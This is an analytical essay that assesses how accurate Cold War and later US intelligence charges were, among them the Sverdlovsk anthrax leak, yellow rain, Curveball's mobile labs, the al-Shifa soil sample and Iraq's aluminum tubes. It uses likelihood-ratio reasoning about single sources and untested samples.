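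American intelligence officers were not persuaded by the Soviet claim that bad meat caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak, and one of their best arguments used no secret evidence. In *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (1988), David Einsel, an officer at the National Intelligence Council, pointed out that by the Soviet doctors' own figures about two-thirds of the victims were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. He thought this fitted an accident that struck people at work far better than bad meat, which families would have shared. The whole Soviet Union normally had about 17 cases of intestinal anthrax a year.

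The dispute ended when outsiders reached Sverdlovsk. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, told President Bush that an accident at a military installation had caused the outbreak. Meselson led a team to the city that June and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from an official list of the dead, gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies and interviews with families.

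Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty of the locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from the military laboratory to the city's southern edge. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. The wind had blown along that line for most of Monday, 2 April, shortly before the first cases, and seldom did so again that month. Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended military reserve classes inside it that began that Monday.

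Contaminated meat would not have caused anthrax cases that followed the wind. The map also did not rely on the émigrés or American intelligence, and its lead author had doubted the conclusion for years before he published it. He told reporters it was "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Yeltsin's admission was weaker evidence, because the head of his disarmament committee soon cast doubt on it.

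The team's findings also show how strong the original evidence was. Health officials had set up highway checkpoints to confiscate uninspected meat, so roadblocks would have appeared whether people had inhaled anthrax or eaten it. Soldiers had taken little or no part in the public health work, so the CIA had reached the right conclusion partly from a premise that seems to have been wrong. The long run of deaths had misled everyone because researchers had forgotten studies from the 1950s showing that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to make someone ill. Analysts therefore had not needed to explain the later deaths by a second wave of infected meat, the idea that made Meselson suspicious.

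The public charge greatly overstated the number of casualties. In a 1986 pamphlet, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) claimed hundreds of deaths and perhaps 1,000 or more cases. Meselson and colleagues could document 66 deaths and 11 survivors. The émigré's figure of 40 to 60 deaths, which the CIA had in October 1979, was much closer. The estimates became less accurate as more rumors came in.

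The amount of anthrax that escaped is still disputed. The DIA had put the release at up to 10 kilograms, while Meselson and colleagues estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. American analysts insisted it must have been pounds, and William Patrick, a veteran of the old US germ weapons program, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at the lower figure. The amount matters because a tiny leak could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed, while kilograms would mean production. Alibek and other insiders later described a production plant. Wampler and Blanton report that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. The main claim, that anthrax escaped by accident from a military germ facility, held up, but the casualty figures were inflated.

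### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, told journalists in West Berlin that the Soviet Union was supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi. Haig and his successor, George Shultz, followed this with reports that listed about 400 attacks between 1975 and mid-1982, most of them on the Hmong, a highland people in Laos who had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War. In February 1982 the CIA estimated thousands of deaths. The administration included the charge in its first report to Congress on Soviet treaty violations, in 1984, and kept repeating it through 1987 (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson 1987, *Yellow Rain*).

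Refugees in Thailand described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that fell like rain, and they handed over leaves and bark with yellow spots a few millimeters across. Laboratories reported traces of trichothecenes, a group of fungal toxins, in some of this material and in the blood and urine of people who said they had survived attacks. Because it had witnesses, samples and laboratory results, this charge looked far better supported than the one about Sverdlovsk.

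*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson 2008), the fullest account of the testing, found that almost every positive result came from one contractor. Meselson and Robinson were two of the main critics of the yellow rain charge, but much of their account rests on US government telegrams and reports that they obtained through freedom of information requests.

| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Trichothecenes |
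|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota, for the US government | About 80 of blood and urine, plus some environmental samples | In nearly 40 percent of the blood and urine samples |
| Rutgers University, for ABC News | One environmental sample | Found |
| US Army Chemical Systems Laboratory | 251 environmental | None |
| Porton Down, Britain's chemical defense laboratory | About 50 environmental, 20 medical | None |
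| Swedish defense research institute | About 50 | None |
| French chemical defense laboratory | Number not stated | None |

The Army laboratory and Porton Down also tested portions of the sample in which the Minnesota laboratory had found the most toxin, 143 parts per million. Both should have been able to detect a few parts per million, but neither found any toxin. The Minnesota laboratory had published more than twenty papers on trichothecenes in the previous four years, so traces from its own stocks could have contaminated the samples and produced false positives.

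The Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center, which ran the Minnesota contract, replied that the toxins had decayed before the other laboratories did their tests. Meselson and Robinson answer that the pure toxins are stable and that they know of no experiment showing such decay in stored samples. But the toxins do break down inside the body, which weakens the blood evidence. Army scientists who injected monkeys with T-2, the main toxin at issue, found that a blood test for its breakdown product was useful only for the first six hours. The refugees gave blood weeks after the alleged attacks, following a long trek out of Laos. By then a real victim would have had hardly more toxin in the blood than anyone else, so a positive test was about as likely whether or not there had been an attack (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

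In 1987 a member of the center's own staff tabulated Minnesota's results for 146 people whom investigators had listed as controls, meaning people with no claimed exposure. Twenty-four had tested positive, although Haig, Shultz and the Minnesota laboratory had all said that no control had. Alleged victims tested positive at a higher rate, but nobody has published records good enough to show whether exposure, diet or laboratory contamination caused the difference.

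In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down looked at one of the yellow spots under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Government laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 spots and powders and found the same in every case. When American officials disclosed the pollen finding in November 1982, they suggested the Soviets had added pollen to carry the toxin into the lungs. Sharon Watson, the Army intelligence analyst who had first proposed the toxin theory, called it a "very clever mixture".

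Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, tested that idea in early 1983. The pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots had the same blend, even on the same leaf. A weapon from a Soviet factory would have been more uniform. Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild bees in Thailand, realized that the description matched bee droppings. In March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched a swarm in Thailand shower an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of yellow spots. The bees flew too high to be easily seen. Villagers in eastern China had reported the same thing in 1976, and some blamed aircraft, but Chinese scientists traced it to bees.

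The remaining evidence was refugee testimony. The Army's first interviewers had spoken only to refugees who said they had seen attacks, and their questionnaire opened by asking about the person's health before "this incident". From November 1983, a joint team from the State and Defense Departments redid the interviews in Thailand. One man who had described an attack "with his own eyes" now said that others had told him about it. A commander who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia Mountain, where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened, denied ever seeing one. The team investigated 36 suspected attacks between December 1983 and June 1984 and found no clear medical evidence for any of them. In November 1985 it told Washington that the information on the Hmong was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions, a judgment the government never published.

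Defenders say that the attacks had largely stopped by the time this team arrived. They also point to similar reports from three countries. Katz and Singer (2022), in *Yellow Rain*, note that Hmong in Laos, Khmer Rouge fighters in Cambodia and resistance fighters in Afghanistan described similar attacks and symptoms, including vomiting, bleeding and blistering. The similarity is not strong corroboration, because disease, smoke and blast injuries are common in any war and can cause most of these symptoms. The Haig report compared the symptoms only with those of poisons. Some Hmong writers still argue that the case needs more investigation.

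Evidence that a real campaign should have left behind never turned up. Refugees brought out many samples of the supposed poison but no chemical munition. Merle Pribbenow, a CIA officer in the region from 1981 to 1983, wrote that none of the hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers his colleagues had questioned knew of anything like yellow rain. Inquiries into the Soviet germ weapons program after 1991 also found no trichothecene weapon, though this is weaker evidence because the military laboratories were closed to outsiders.

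The US government has never withdrawn the charge. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a State Department paper, quoted the 1984 finding on toxins as an example from the early reports without correcting it. The public charge counts as inflated by the rule we set out earlier, because Haig and Shultz presented as established fact something the government's own laboratory and field team could not confirm. Ruling out that someone used a lethal chemical in Laos at some point is harder, since the investigators worked from Thailand and no Western observer saw an attack.

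### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 let each side build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward. A large radar deep inland could help guide a nationwide missile defense, which the treaty banned. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and facing northeast across Siberia.

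The satellite images nearly settled the matter by themselves, because the radar's position and direction were the violation. Moscow could not deny that the building existed, so it said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. It also let a congressional delegation and a group of American government experts visit sites connected with the ABM charges. The Americans meanwhile warned that they would sign no new strategic arms treaty until the Soviets corrected the violation.

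In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar was "a clear violation", and Ford notes that by 1991 the Soviets had begun to dismantle it. Moscow stood to gain from conceding because it wanted a new arms treaty, so the admission alone is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. But if the radar had really been meant for tracking satellites, dismantling it would have been a large sacrifice. The charge of a treaty violation held up, but the admission did not confirm the more alarming suspicion that the radar was a step towards a nationwide missile defense.

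### The size of Soviet nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. American officials could not measure Soviet tests on site, so they estimated the yield, or explosive force, from seismic waves recorded abroad. In 1984 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" but admitted that the evidence was ambiguous.

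Seismologists convert a magnitude *m* into a yield *Y*, in kilotons, with a formula of this kind:

*m* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *Y*

They find *a* and *b* from explosions of known yield, which for Americans were mostly in Nevada. Nevada sits above hot, partly molten rock that absorbs much of an explosion's short-wave energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that carries the waves well, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada.

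Typical published values are about 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada, and about 4.45 and 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. With the Nevada values, a magnitude of 6.1 gives about 490 kilotons, a gross violation. With the Semipalatinsk values, it gives about 160 kilotons, which is close to the limit and well within the uncertainty of the method. American agencies already applied some correction for the rock, and the argument was over whether the correction was large enough. In 1986 the CIA adopted a larger correction, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields.

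The two governments then tested the conversion from seismic magnitude to yield together in the Joint Verification Experiment. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk. The American team ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it, a method that does not depend on how rock carries seismic waves over long distances. Both explosions were within the limit, yet distant seismographs recorded a clearly larger magnitude for the Soviet one. A legal test could therefore produce a magnitude that had looked like a violation.

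One explosion cannot prove that every earlier test was legal, and a few may have slightly exceeded the limit. The charge still counts as inflated, though less so than the yellow rain charge, because officials had said "likely" and acknowledged the ambiguity.

### What the four charges have in common

The British committee on Iraq intelligence often rated physical samples above oral reports, but these four charges suggest that samples deserve this preference only when someone has checked what they show. Refugees handed over at least 100 of the yellow spots, but the claim that the spots came from a weapon depended on trace chemistry that no government laboratory could reproduce. The seismic readings were accurate, and independent scientists around the world had their own, but the formula for converting them into yields was based on a different kind of rock. The radar charge required almost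 no inference of this kind.

The Sverdlovsk charge fits this pattern less neatly. It was right, even though its sources were second-hand and partly wrong. The prior odds probably explain much of this. The Soviet Union had a huge germ weapons program, and Compound 19 was already a suspect site, so even modest evidence was enough to make a leak there likely. The trichothecene charge also concerned a treaty that Moscow was breaking, but it depended on Moscow having a weapon that nobody has found in the Soviet program.

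Meselson was right about yellow rain but wrong for years about Sverdlovsk. Wampler and Blanton think the weakness of the yellow rain evidence probably strengthened his doubts about Sverdlovsk, since the same agencies backed both charges. The inference was reasonable, but it misled him. Seeing the secret file had not been enough for him to tell who was right. He had visited the forests of Thailand to examine the yellow rain claims, but on Sverdlovsk he had only the testimony of Soviet doctors until 1992.

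These four famous charges cannot give a success rate for any type of source, and each type appears only once or twice. They also cannot show how much politics distorted the evidence, because they all came from one administration and the politics behind them were largely the same. The administration was eager to press all four, so its eagerness was a poor guide to which were true. Testing whether that eagerness also made the errors worse would require charges from governments with less reason to make them.

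## What happens when a claim hangs on one source or one sample?

In the yellow rain case, American officials could cite accounts from many refugees and dozens of positive samples, though one laboratory had produced nearly all the positive results. Two later American claims had even narrower support. In 2003, the main evidence that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories was the word of one Iraqi asylum seeker. In 1998, President Bill Clinton had a factory in Sudan destroyed, and the main evidence linking it to chemical weapons was one soil sample.

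### The informant called Curveball

The asylum seeker, known to American agencies by the code name Curveball, was a chemical engineer. According to Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, Germany's Federal Intelligence Service, the BND, questioned him extensively between January 2000 and September 2001. He said he had helped Iraq's Military Industrial Commission build vehicles for making germ weapons from 1995. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, records that he described seven production units, three of them already making germ agent. He named six locations and several engineers. He also said he had been present in 1998 when an accident killed twelve workers.

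Curveball's reports changed what the agencies were willing to assert. Before 2002 they had written that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in the October 2002 estimate they wrote, with high confidence, that it had them. A germ weapons analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau later told Senate investigators that without Curveball's reports, one could honestly have said only that Iraq had a motive for building mobile laboratories and was trying to buy components that would suit them.

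The Germans refused to let American officers question him, saying that he spoke no English and would not talk to Americans. His statements, made in Arabic and English, were translated into German. The Defense Humint Service, the human intelligence branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency, then translated the German into English for American readers. The service circulated almost 100 of his reports but did not try to find out whether he was truthful. Its officials saw their job as passing reports on and left that judgment to the analysts.

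The analysts could check only whether his story was consistent and technically possible, and it did well on both tests. Satellite images showed buildings at the places he named, and American contractors reproduced his design and found that it worked. The agencies therefore described him as "credible" in the October estimate, apparently meaning that his reports were technically plausible. A reader who did not know this would have taken the word as a judgment of his honesty.

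These checks would have come out much the same whether his story was true or false. A competent chemical engineer could describe a workable plant even if Iraq had never built one, and the buildings would have been there regardless. A more useful test went against him. In 2001 two foreign services noticed that satellite images of his main site showed a wall across the path that the trailers supposedly used. American analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. They similarly told a senior policymaker that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors indicated that the laboratories were well hidden, which left no way for a failed search to count against the claim.

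### Where the doubts stopped

In 2005 a commission appointed by President Bush published a report on American intelligence about such weapons. The commission traced the warnings about Curveball through the CIA. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* called the report devastating.

| Date | Warning | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The only American to meet him before the war found that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover | The American told colleagues informally and put it in writing the day before Powell's speech |
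| April 2002 | A second foreign service said he behaved in some ways like a fabricator, though it was inclined to believe much of his story | CIA analysts kept their confidence in him |
| Autumn 2002 | A representative of the service holding him told a CIA division chief that he was unstable and might be inventing his story | The division chief says he told three offices, but he thought other sources supported the claim |
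| December 2002 | A CIA group chief argued that nobody had vetted him and that the agency should not rely on him | An aide to the deputy director played down her doubts in his summary of the meeting |
| January 2003 | The CIA's station reported that the service holding him could not verify his account | The deputy director, John McLaughlin, recalled asking an analyst, who assured him that the reporting was sound |

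Several officials who doubted Curveball did not know how much depended on him. The division chief at first called the German warning "no big deal" because he could not imagine that the case rested on one man. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's clandestine service, said he had not known in December 2002 how central the source was. The aide who called the December meeting did know, and he heard the group chief's objections in person. But he deferred to the analyst who knew the case best, who was also Curveball's firmest defender.

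The division chief said he had warned McLaughlin directly and raised the problem with the CIA's director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before Powell spoke. McLaughlin and Tenet both denied it. The commission concluded that some form of the doubts had reached McLaughlin, and that they became milder as officials wrote them down and passed them up the chain.

Five senior officers of the BND, the German intelligence service, later told Drogin and Goetz of the Los Angeles Times that they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. That is hard to reconcile with his story of the fatal accident during a production run, and the officers had an interest in shifting blame to Washington. Yet the American officer responsible for his reports had written much the same in December 2003, before withdrawing it a month later as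 a misreading. Germany controlled the questioning, and Curveball's words went through two translations before reaching the Americans, so even the content of his claim was in dispute.

### The other informants

The agencies attributed their claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources, and Powell cited four informants. One of them, Curveball, supplied about 100 reports, while the other three supplied one each.

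An asylum seeker reported in June 2001 that Iraq had germ weapons plants on trailers at an armaments factory, but he took it back in October 2003. A defector whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had brought to the Americans described mobile laboratories for research, not production. His first debriefer suspected that he had been coached, and in May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice that some of his information was fabricated. But the agency did not recall the original report, so the October 2002 estimate and Powell's speech both used it. A Defense Humint official who knew of the notice attended the meetings where Powell's staff checked the speech, but didn't realize that the passage came from this defector. The fourth informant said that Iraq had fermenters on trucks and railway cars, and the commission judged his reporting problematic too.

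The best support for Curveball's claim came from Iraqi documents that he had no part in finding. In late 1995, UN inspectors found two handwritten notes on Military Industrial Corporation letterhead that mentioned mobile fermentation. The notes show that somebody in Baghdad had considered the idea, which bears on intent, but they don't mention any vehicles that had been built.

### What searchers found in Iraq

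UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 their leader, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that inspections related to mobile facilities had found food-testing laboratories and seed-processing equipment, but so far no evidence of banned activity. This was modest evidence against the claim, since vehicles can move, but agencies that had been unable to find a single unit themselves should still have given it some weight.

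After the invasion, American and allied forces found two trailers that seemed to confirm Curveball's account. Interviewers showed him photographs, and he picked out components like those he had described. In May 2003 the CIA called the trailers probable germ weapons plants. By then, according to Leading to War, British, American and UN specialists had already concluded that they made hydrogen for balloons. After a long investigation, the Iraq Survey Group agreed and found no evidence that Iraq had possessed or been developing vehicle-mounted systems for producing germ weapons.

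Investigators also checked the man's background. His supervisors, friends and family said that his office had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret work began. The engineers he had named as designers did not know him. Travel records showed that he was abroad when the accident he said he had witnessed happened. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew all his reports in May, more than a year after the invasion. The Los Angeles Times reports that analysts who had pressed the CIA to admit the mistake lost their posts.

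In 2011 the informant, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, told The Guardian that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein. The CIA had guessed that he lied to gain permanent asylum. His explanation is more flattering than the CIA's, so his confession is better evidence that he lied than of why he lied.

The claim about mobile laboratories counts as inflated, and the evidence for this goes beyond the collapse of its source's account. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023) describes the Iraqi government's captured records as showing that Iraq had completely dismantled its weapons programs by the end of the 1990s. *Unravelling the Known Unknowns* (Isenberg and Davis, 2004) had concluded as early as January 2004 that UN inspections had probably succeeded. That July, the Senate Intelligence Committee unanimously found that the statement "Baghdad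 has biological weapons" overstated what the agencies knew and that they had not explained the uncertainty behind it (conclusions reproduced in part by OnTheIssues).

### The soil from Khartoum

On 7 August 1998 bombers attacked the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later the United States, blaming al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan's capital. A CIA operative had collected soil from outside the factory's fence, and a laboratory had reported that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. According to The New York Review of Books, the CIA concluded that only VX production could explain the amount of EMPTA in the sample, and it ruled out an accident.

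The Nation's *The US Bombs a Suspected Qaeda-Run Chemical Plant in Sudan* lists two other claims by officials, that the factory made no medical or commercial products and that it belonged directly to bin Laden's business network. Shortly before the embassy bombings, White House counterterrorism staff had written that bin Laden had invested in VX production in Sudan and almost certainly had access to it. Bill Richardson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, pointed to bin Laden's ties with Sudan's Military Industrial Corporation and to Sudanese dealings with Iraq over VX. If true, these reports made it more likely that someone in Sudan was working on nerve agent, but they did little to show that the work was happening at this factory.

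The claim about medicines failed first. Al-Shifa made much of Sudan's supply of drugs for people and animals, as the World Socialist Web Site (1999) and many others reported. Officials were still citing the soil sample in February 1999, although The Nation, which was scathing about Clinton, wrote that the administration backed down from all its claims within days. The international body overseeing the chemical weapons treaty contradicted the officials' argument that EMPTA had no legitimate use, according to a New York Times report relayed by the World Socialist Web Site (1998), a partisan outlet.

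With the other claims weakened, the strength of the case depended on how the CIA had handled the soil. Laboratories normally keep a chain of custody, a record of who held a sample, when, and in what conditions. They also test control samples, here soil from elsewhere in the neighborhood, to see whether the chemical turns up away from the suspect building. They split the sample and seal part of it so that someone else can repeat the test. Officials published none of this. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reported that they had released little beyond the finding and a rough chronology. The operative supposedly took the sample two months before the strike, and the laboratory analyzed it a month after that.

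One of the European laboratories working for the factory's owner, Salah Idris, added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and measured how fast it broke down. After five days, the laboratory could recover less than 2 percent. If the CIA's soil sat in ordinary conditions for a month, almost none should have been left. Perhaps the operative froze or dried the soil, the original contamination was enormous, the chemical got into the sample later, or the CIA's laboratory misidentified it. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, though a custody record could have narrowed the possibilities.

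Idris's laboratories also looked for EMPA, which EMPTA turns into. EMPA probably persists for years, since British scientists had found a very similar residue of the nerve agent sarin in soil from a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after a chemical attack. Thomas Tullius, a Boston University chemist who oversaw the study for Idris, said samples came from 13 places on the site, including an intact septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole factory. None contained EMPTA or EMPA.

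The Institute for Public Accuracy's *U.S. Bombing of Sudan* (1999) notes that Idris was paying for these tests and later sued the US government. The samples also came from a bombed site, and from inside the grounds rather than where the operative had dug. Even so, a factory making a nerve-agent ingredient in any quantity should have left residue in its own septic tank. The result is good evidence that al-Shifa did not produce EMPTA, but much weaker evidence that nobody ever spilled a little of it outside.

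The Americans may have been right to suspect nerve-agent work in Sudan but wrong about the site. The New York Review of Books cites later testimony by Jamal al-Fadl, a former member of bin Laden's network, about a compound at Hilat Koko, a few miles from al-Shifa. According to the Los Angeles Times (1998), UN inspectors who suspected that Iraq had moved some chemical weapons work to Sudan were also interested in a different site, a smaller and more heavily guarded facility elsewhere in Khartoum. They had no firm evidence and could not demand access. The charge against al-Shifa counts as inflated because officials presented it with a certainty that the evidence never supported, but the wider question of nerve-agent work in Sudan is unresolved.

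### How far one positive test should move us

Suppose a test catches 95 percent of the sites that make nerve agent and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sites that don't. The chance that a flagged site makes nerve agent also depends on how likely that was before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent.

If 5 percent of the sites an agency might sample are guilty, then 2,000 such sites include 100 guilty ones and 1,900 innocent ones. A test that flags 95 percent of guilty sites and 5 percent of innocent ones would flag 95 of each. Half of the 190 positive results come from guilty sites, so a positive result gives the claim a 50 percent chance of being true. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by the likelihood ratio of 19 (95 divided by 5) gives the same answer, revised odds of 1 to 1.

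The chance that a site is guilty after a positive result depends on how likely guilt was before the test. The same result raises a 1 percent chance of guilt to 16 percent, and a 20 percent chance to 83 percent. Intelligence about bin Laden's interest in nerve agent was a reason to start with a higher probability for Sudan than for most countries. But that probability has to be divided among all the places in Sudan where the work could have been happening, and at least one other site in Khartoum looked more suspicious than al-Shifa.

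How much a second laboratory can help depends on where false alarms come from. If its errors are unrelated to the first laboratory's, a second positive raises the probability that the claim is true from 50 percent to 95 percent. But if most false alarms arise because the soil contains the chemical for some innocent reason, the second laboratory will find it too. Suppose that explains four in five false alarms. Repeating the test then leaves about 90 guilty sites and 72 innocent ones, so the probability rises only to about 55 percent. Control samples and fresh soil would help more. All these figures are invented. Nobody has published the real error rate for the test on the al-Shifa soil. The CIA concluded that only VX production could explain the result, which amounted to treating that rate as close to zero.

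### What one source can support

A single source can be right, as Vladimir Pasechnik was about Biopreparat in October 1989. One insider's word can give a government good reason to investigate, press for inspections or protest in private. It can support more than that only if somebody has established that he worked where he says he did. Curveball, also a single source, claimed direct access, but nobody confirmed this before the war, and the investigators who checked afterwards found it was false.

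A source's own reports can't independently establish his reliability, however many he files. A hundred reports from Curveball gave the agencies more detail, but together they were still only one piece of evidence about whether he was lying. Similarly, a sample tested without a control provides no independent check on the reliability of its result.

Leaders sometimes have to act on poor odds when waiting could be catastrophic, so there is a serious argument that an even chance of nerve agent in bin Laden's hands justified the al-Shifa strike. But that argument has to account for the harm of being wrong, which here included the loss of much of a poor country's medicine supply. It also requires officials to tell the public that the odds were about even, and they had made a far stronger claim.

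Ordinary safeguards would have helped in both cases. Direct questioning exposed Curveball in 2004, when interviewers asked him about a wall that the agencies had known about since 2001. His family was still in Iraq, which justified hiding his name from the public but not keeping trained American questioners away from him. The CIA could have refused to build a public case on a man it wasn't allowed to interview. With al-Shifa, an outside laboratory could have tested a sealed portion of the soil without learning who had collected it. International inspectors did this with the Salisbury samples twenty years later.

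The third safeguard was a written dissent. The State Department's intelligence bureau had strong doubts about al-Shifa, but officials left them out of the public case. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, the agencies recorded their disagreements about nuclear weapons, and readers with access to the secret text could see them. They recorded no significant disagreement about germ weapons, because the CIA officers who doubted Curveball did not draft that section and raised their strongest objections after it had gone to press. Powell and his staff then spent several days cutting doubtful material from his speech, but they kept the claim about mobile laboratories. The commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had told him of the doubts about Curveball, the main source for that claim.

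## How reliable was inference from indirect signs?

Curveball and the al-Shifa soil at least looked like direct evidence. When agencies have no witness or sample, they have to rely on inference, and each step adds an assumption. The argument from Iraq's aluminum tubes had four steps: the tubes could work in centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium), Iraq meant to use them that way, it was therefore rebuilding its nuclear program, and it could have a bomb within the decade. If each step has an 80 percent chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones are, the whole argument has about a 41 percent chance of holding (0.8⁴). Even if the argument failed, Iraq could still have had a nuclear program unrelated to the tubes.

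### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a strong aluminum alloy, and they later got samples from a shipment bound for Iraq. That April, according to The New York Times, a junior CIA analyst first championed the theory that the tubes were for centrifuges. The WMD Commission, the presidential commission that also investigated Curveball, sets out who believed what about the tubes in its *Case Study*.

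| Body | Relevant expertise | View of the tubes |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Weapons analysis in general | Most likely for centrifuges |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Foreign militaries | Most likely for centrifuges |
| National Ground Intelligence Center (US Army) | Conventional weapons, including rockets | Very unlikely to be for rockets |
| Energy Department | Nuclear technology, including centrifuges | More likely for rockets |
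| State Department's intelligence bureau | Foreign policy | More likely for rockets |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Nuclear inspections | Likely for rockets |

The government's centrifuge experts thought the tubes would make poor centrifuges, and its rocket experts thought they would make poor rockets. The rocket question was easier to check, because in 1996 Iraq had declared to the IAEA an 81-millimeter rocket, the Nasser 81, that used the same alloy and had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness. The Energy Department had circulated those dimensions in August 2001, but the Army center's two rocket analysts said they had not known them.

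This match was strong evidence that the tubes were for rockets, because anyone making Nasser rockets would order that size and a centrifuge builder would have no particular reason to. The CIA instead emphasized that the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge. Every agency accepted this, but as with other dual-use goods, it showed little about what Iraq intended.

Even as centrifuge parts, the tubes made little sense. Tests at Oak Ridge, an Energy Department laboratory, suggested that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 such machines to make one bomb a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, and the department pointed out that no country trying to acquire the bomb had ever run so many. The CIA hired contractors to spin the tubes at high speed. In January 2003, their results first suggested that the tubes were too weak. After a correction, the results suggested that the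 tubes were strong enough, but the Energy Department did not accept the correction.

The agencies also cited the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how much Iraq wanted them. But the Energy Department got an American quote of $19.27 for a tube made to looser tolerances. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that the Nasser copied. The agency refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) argued that the agencies had known enough to raise serious doubts long before the war.

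After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no centrifuge design that used 81-millimeter tubes. Iraqi engineers said they had asked for precise tubes to make the rockets more accurate, and some had tightened the specifications to look effective to a demanding boss. The rocket explanation left some questions open, since Iraq had accepted cruder homemade tubes for the same rockets just before the war. The Survey Group attributed the inconsistency to inefficiency and fear of superiors. That explanation is somewhat weak, but Iraq would have needed a whole enrichment program to use the tubes in centrifuges, and the searchers found none. CIA analysts eventually agreed that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

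The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It relied on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of its nuclear scientists, and reports of a uranium deal with Niger that turned out to be based on forged documents. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. In its dissent, which the Senate Intelligence Committee published, the bureau called the evidence inadequate and declined to predict when Iraq might get a bomb.

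The Carnegie Endowment's *The Intelligence Bell Curve* (2003) reports that Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, later said the White House had "connected a lot of dots from multiple sources". Combining evidence does not strengthen a claim if each piece is equally likely whether or not the threat is real. Ten purchases with a likelihood ratio of 1, for example, have a combined ratio of 1.

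### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 the United States suspected that North Korea was hiding nuclear work in a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri, about 50 miles from its nuclear center at Yongbyon. FAS's *Kumchangni* lists the signs, including a large military guard, high-voltage wiring, dams, and a cavern big enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. Kim Deog-ryong, a South Korean opposition lawmaker, claimed that the site would hold reactors and a plant for extracting plutonium, and would soon produce enough of it for eight to ten bombs a year.

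Kenneth Quinones, a former State Department desk officer for North Korea, disagreed. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, he argued from his own travels that the country put many kinds of facilities underground, and he urged Washington to inspect the site before drawing conclusions. When a government builds so many kinds of facilities underground, a tunnel is poor evidence of any particular use.

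North Korea first demanded $300 million for access, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, but dropped the demand. In May 1999 fourteen Americans spent three days at the site. They measured every underground area and crossed the tunnels repeatedly by their own route, according to the State Department's account, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). Almost all the tunnels were bare rock and showed no sign of ever having held equipment. The US government concluded that the site was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, though North Korea could adapt it with substantial changes. A second team found the tunnels unchanged and empty in May 2000, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

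Kim's claim counts as inflated. The American government had claimed less, saying that the site was suspect and might have a nuclear purpose, so the visits answered its question more than they refuted its public position. They showed that the site held no reactor, but not why North Korea had dug it.

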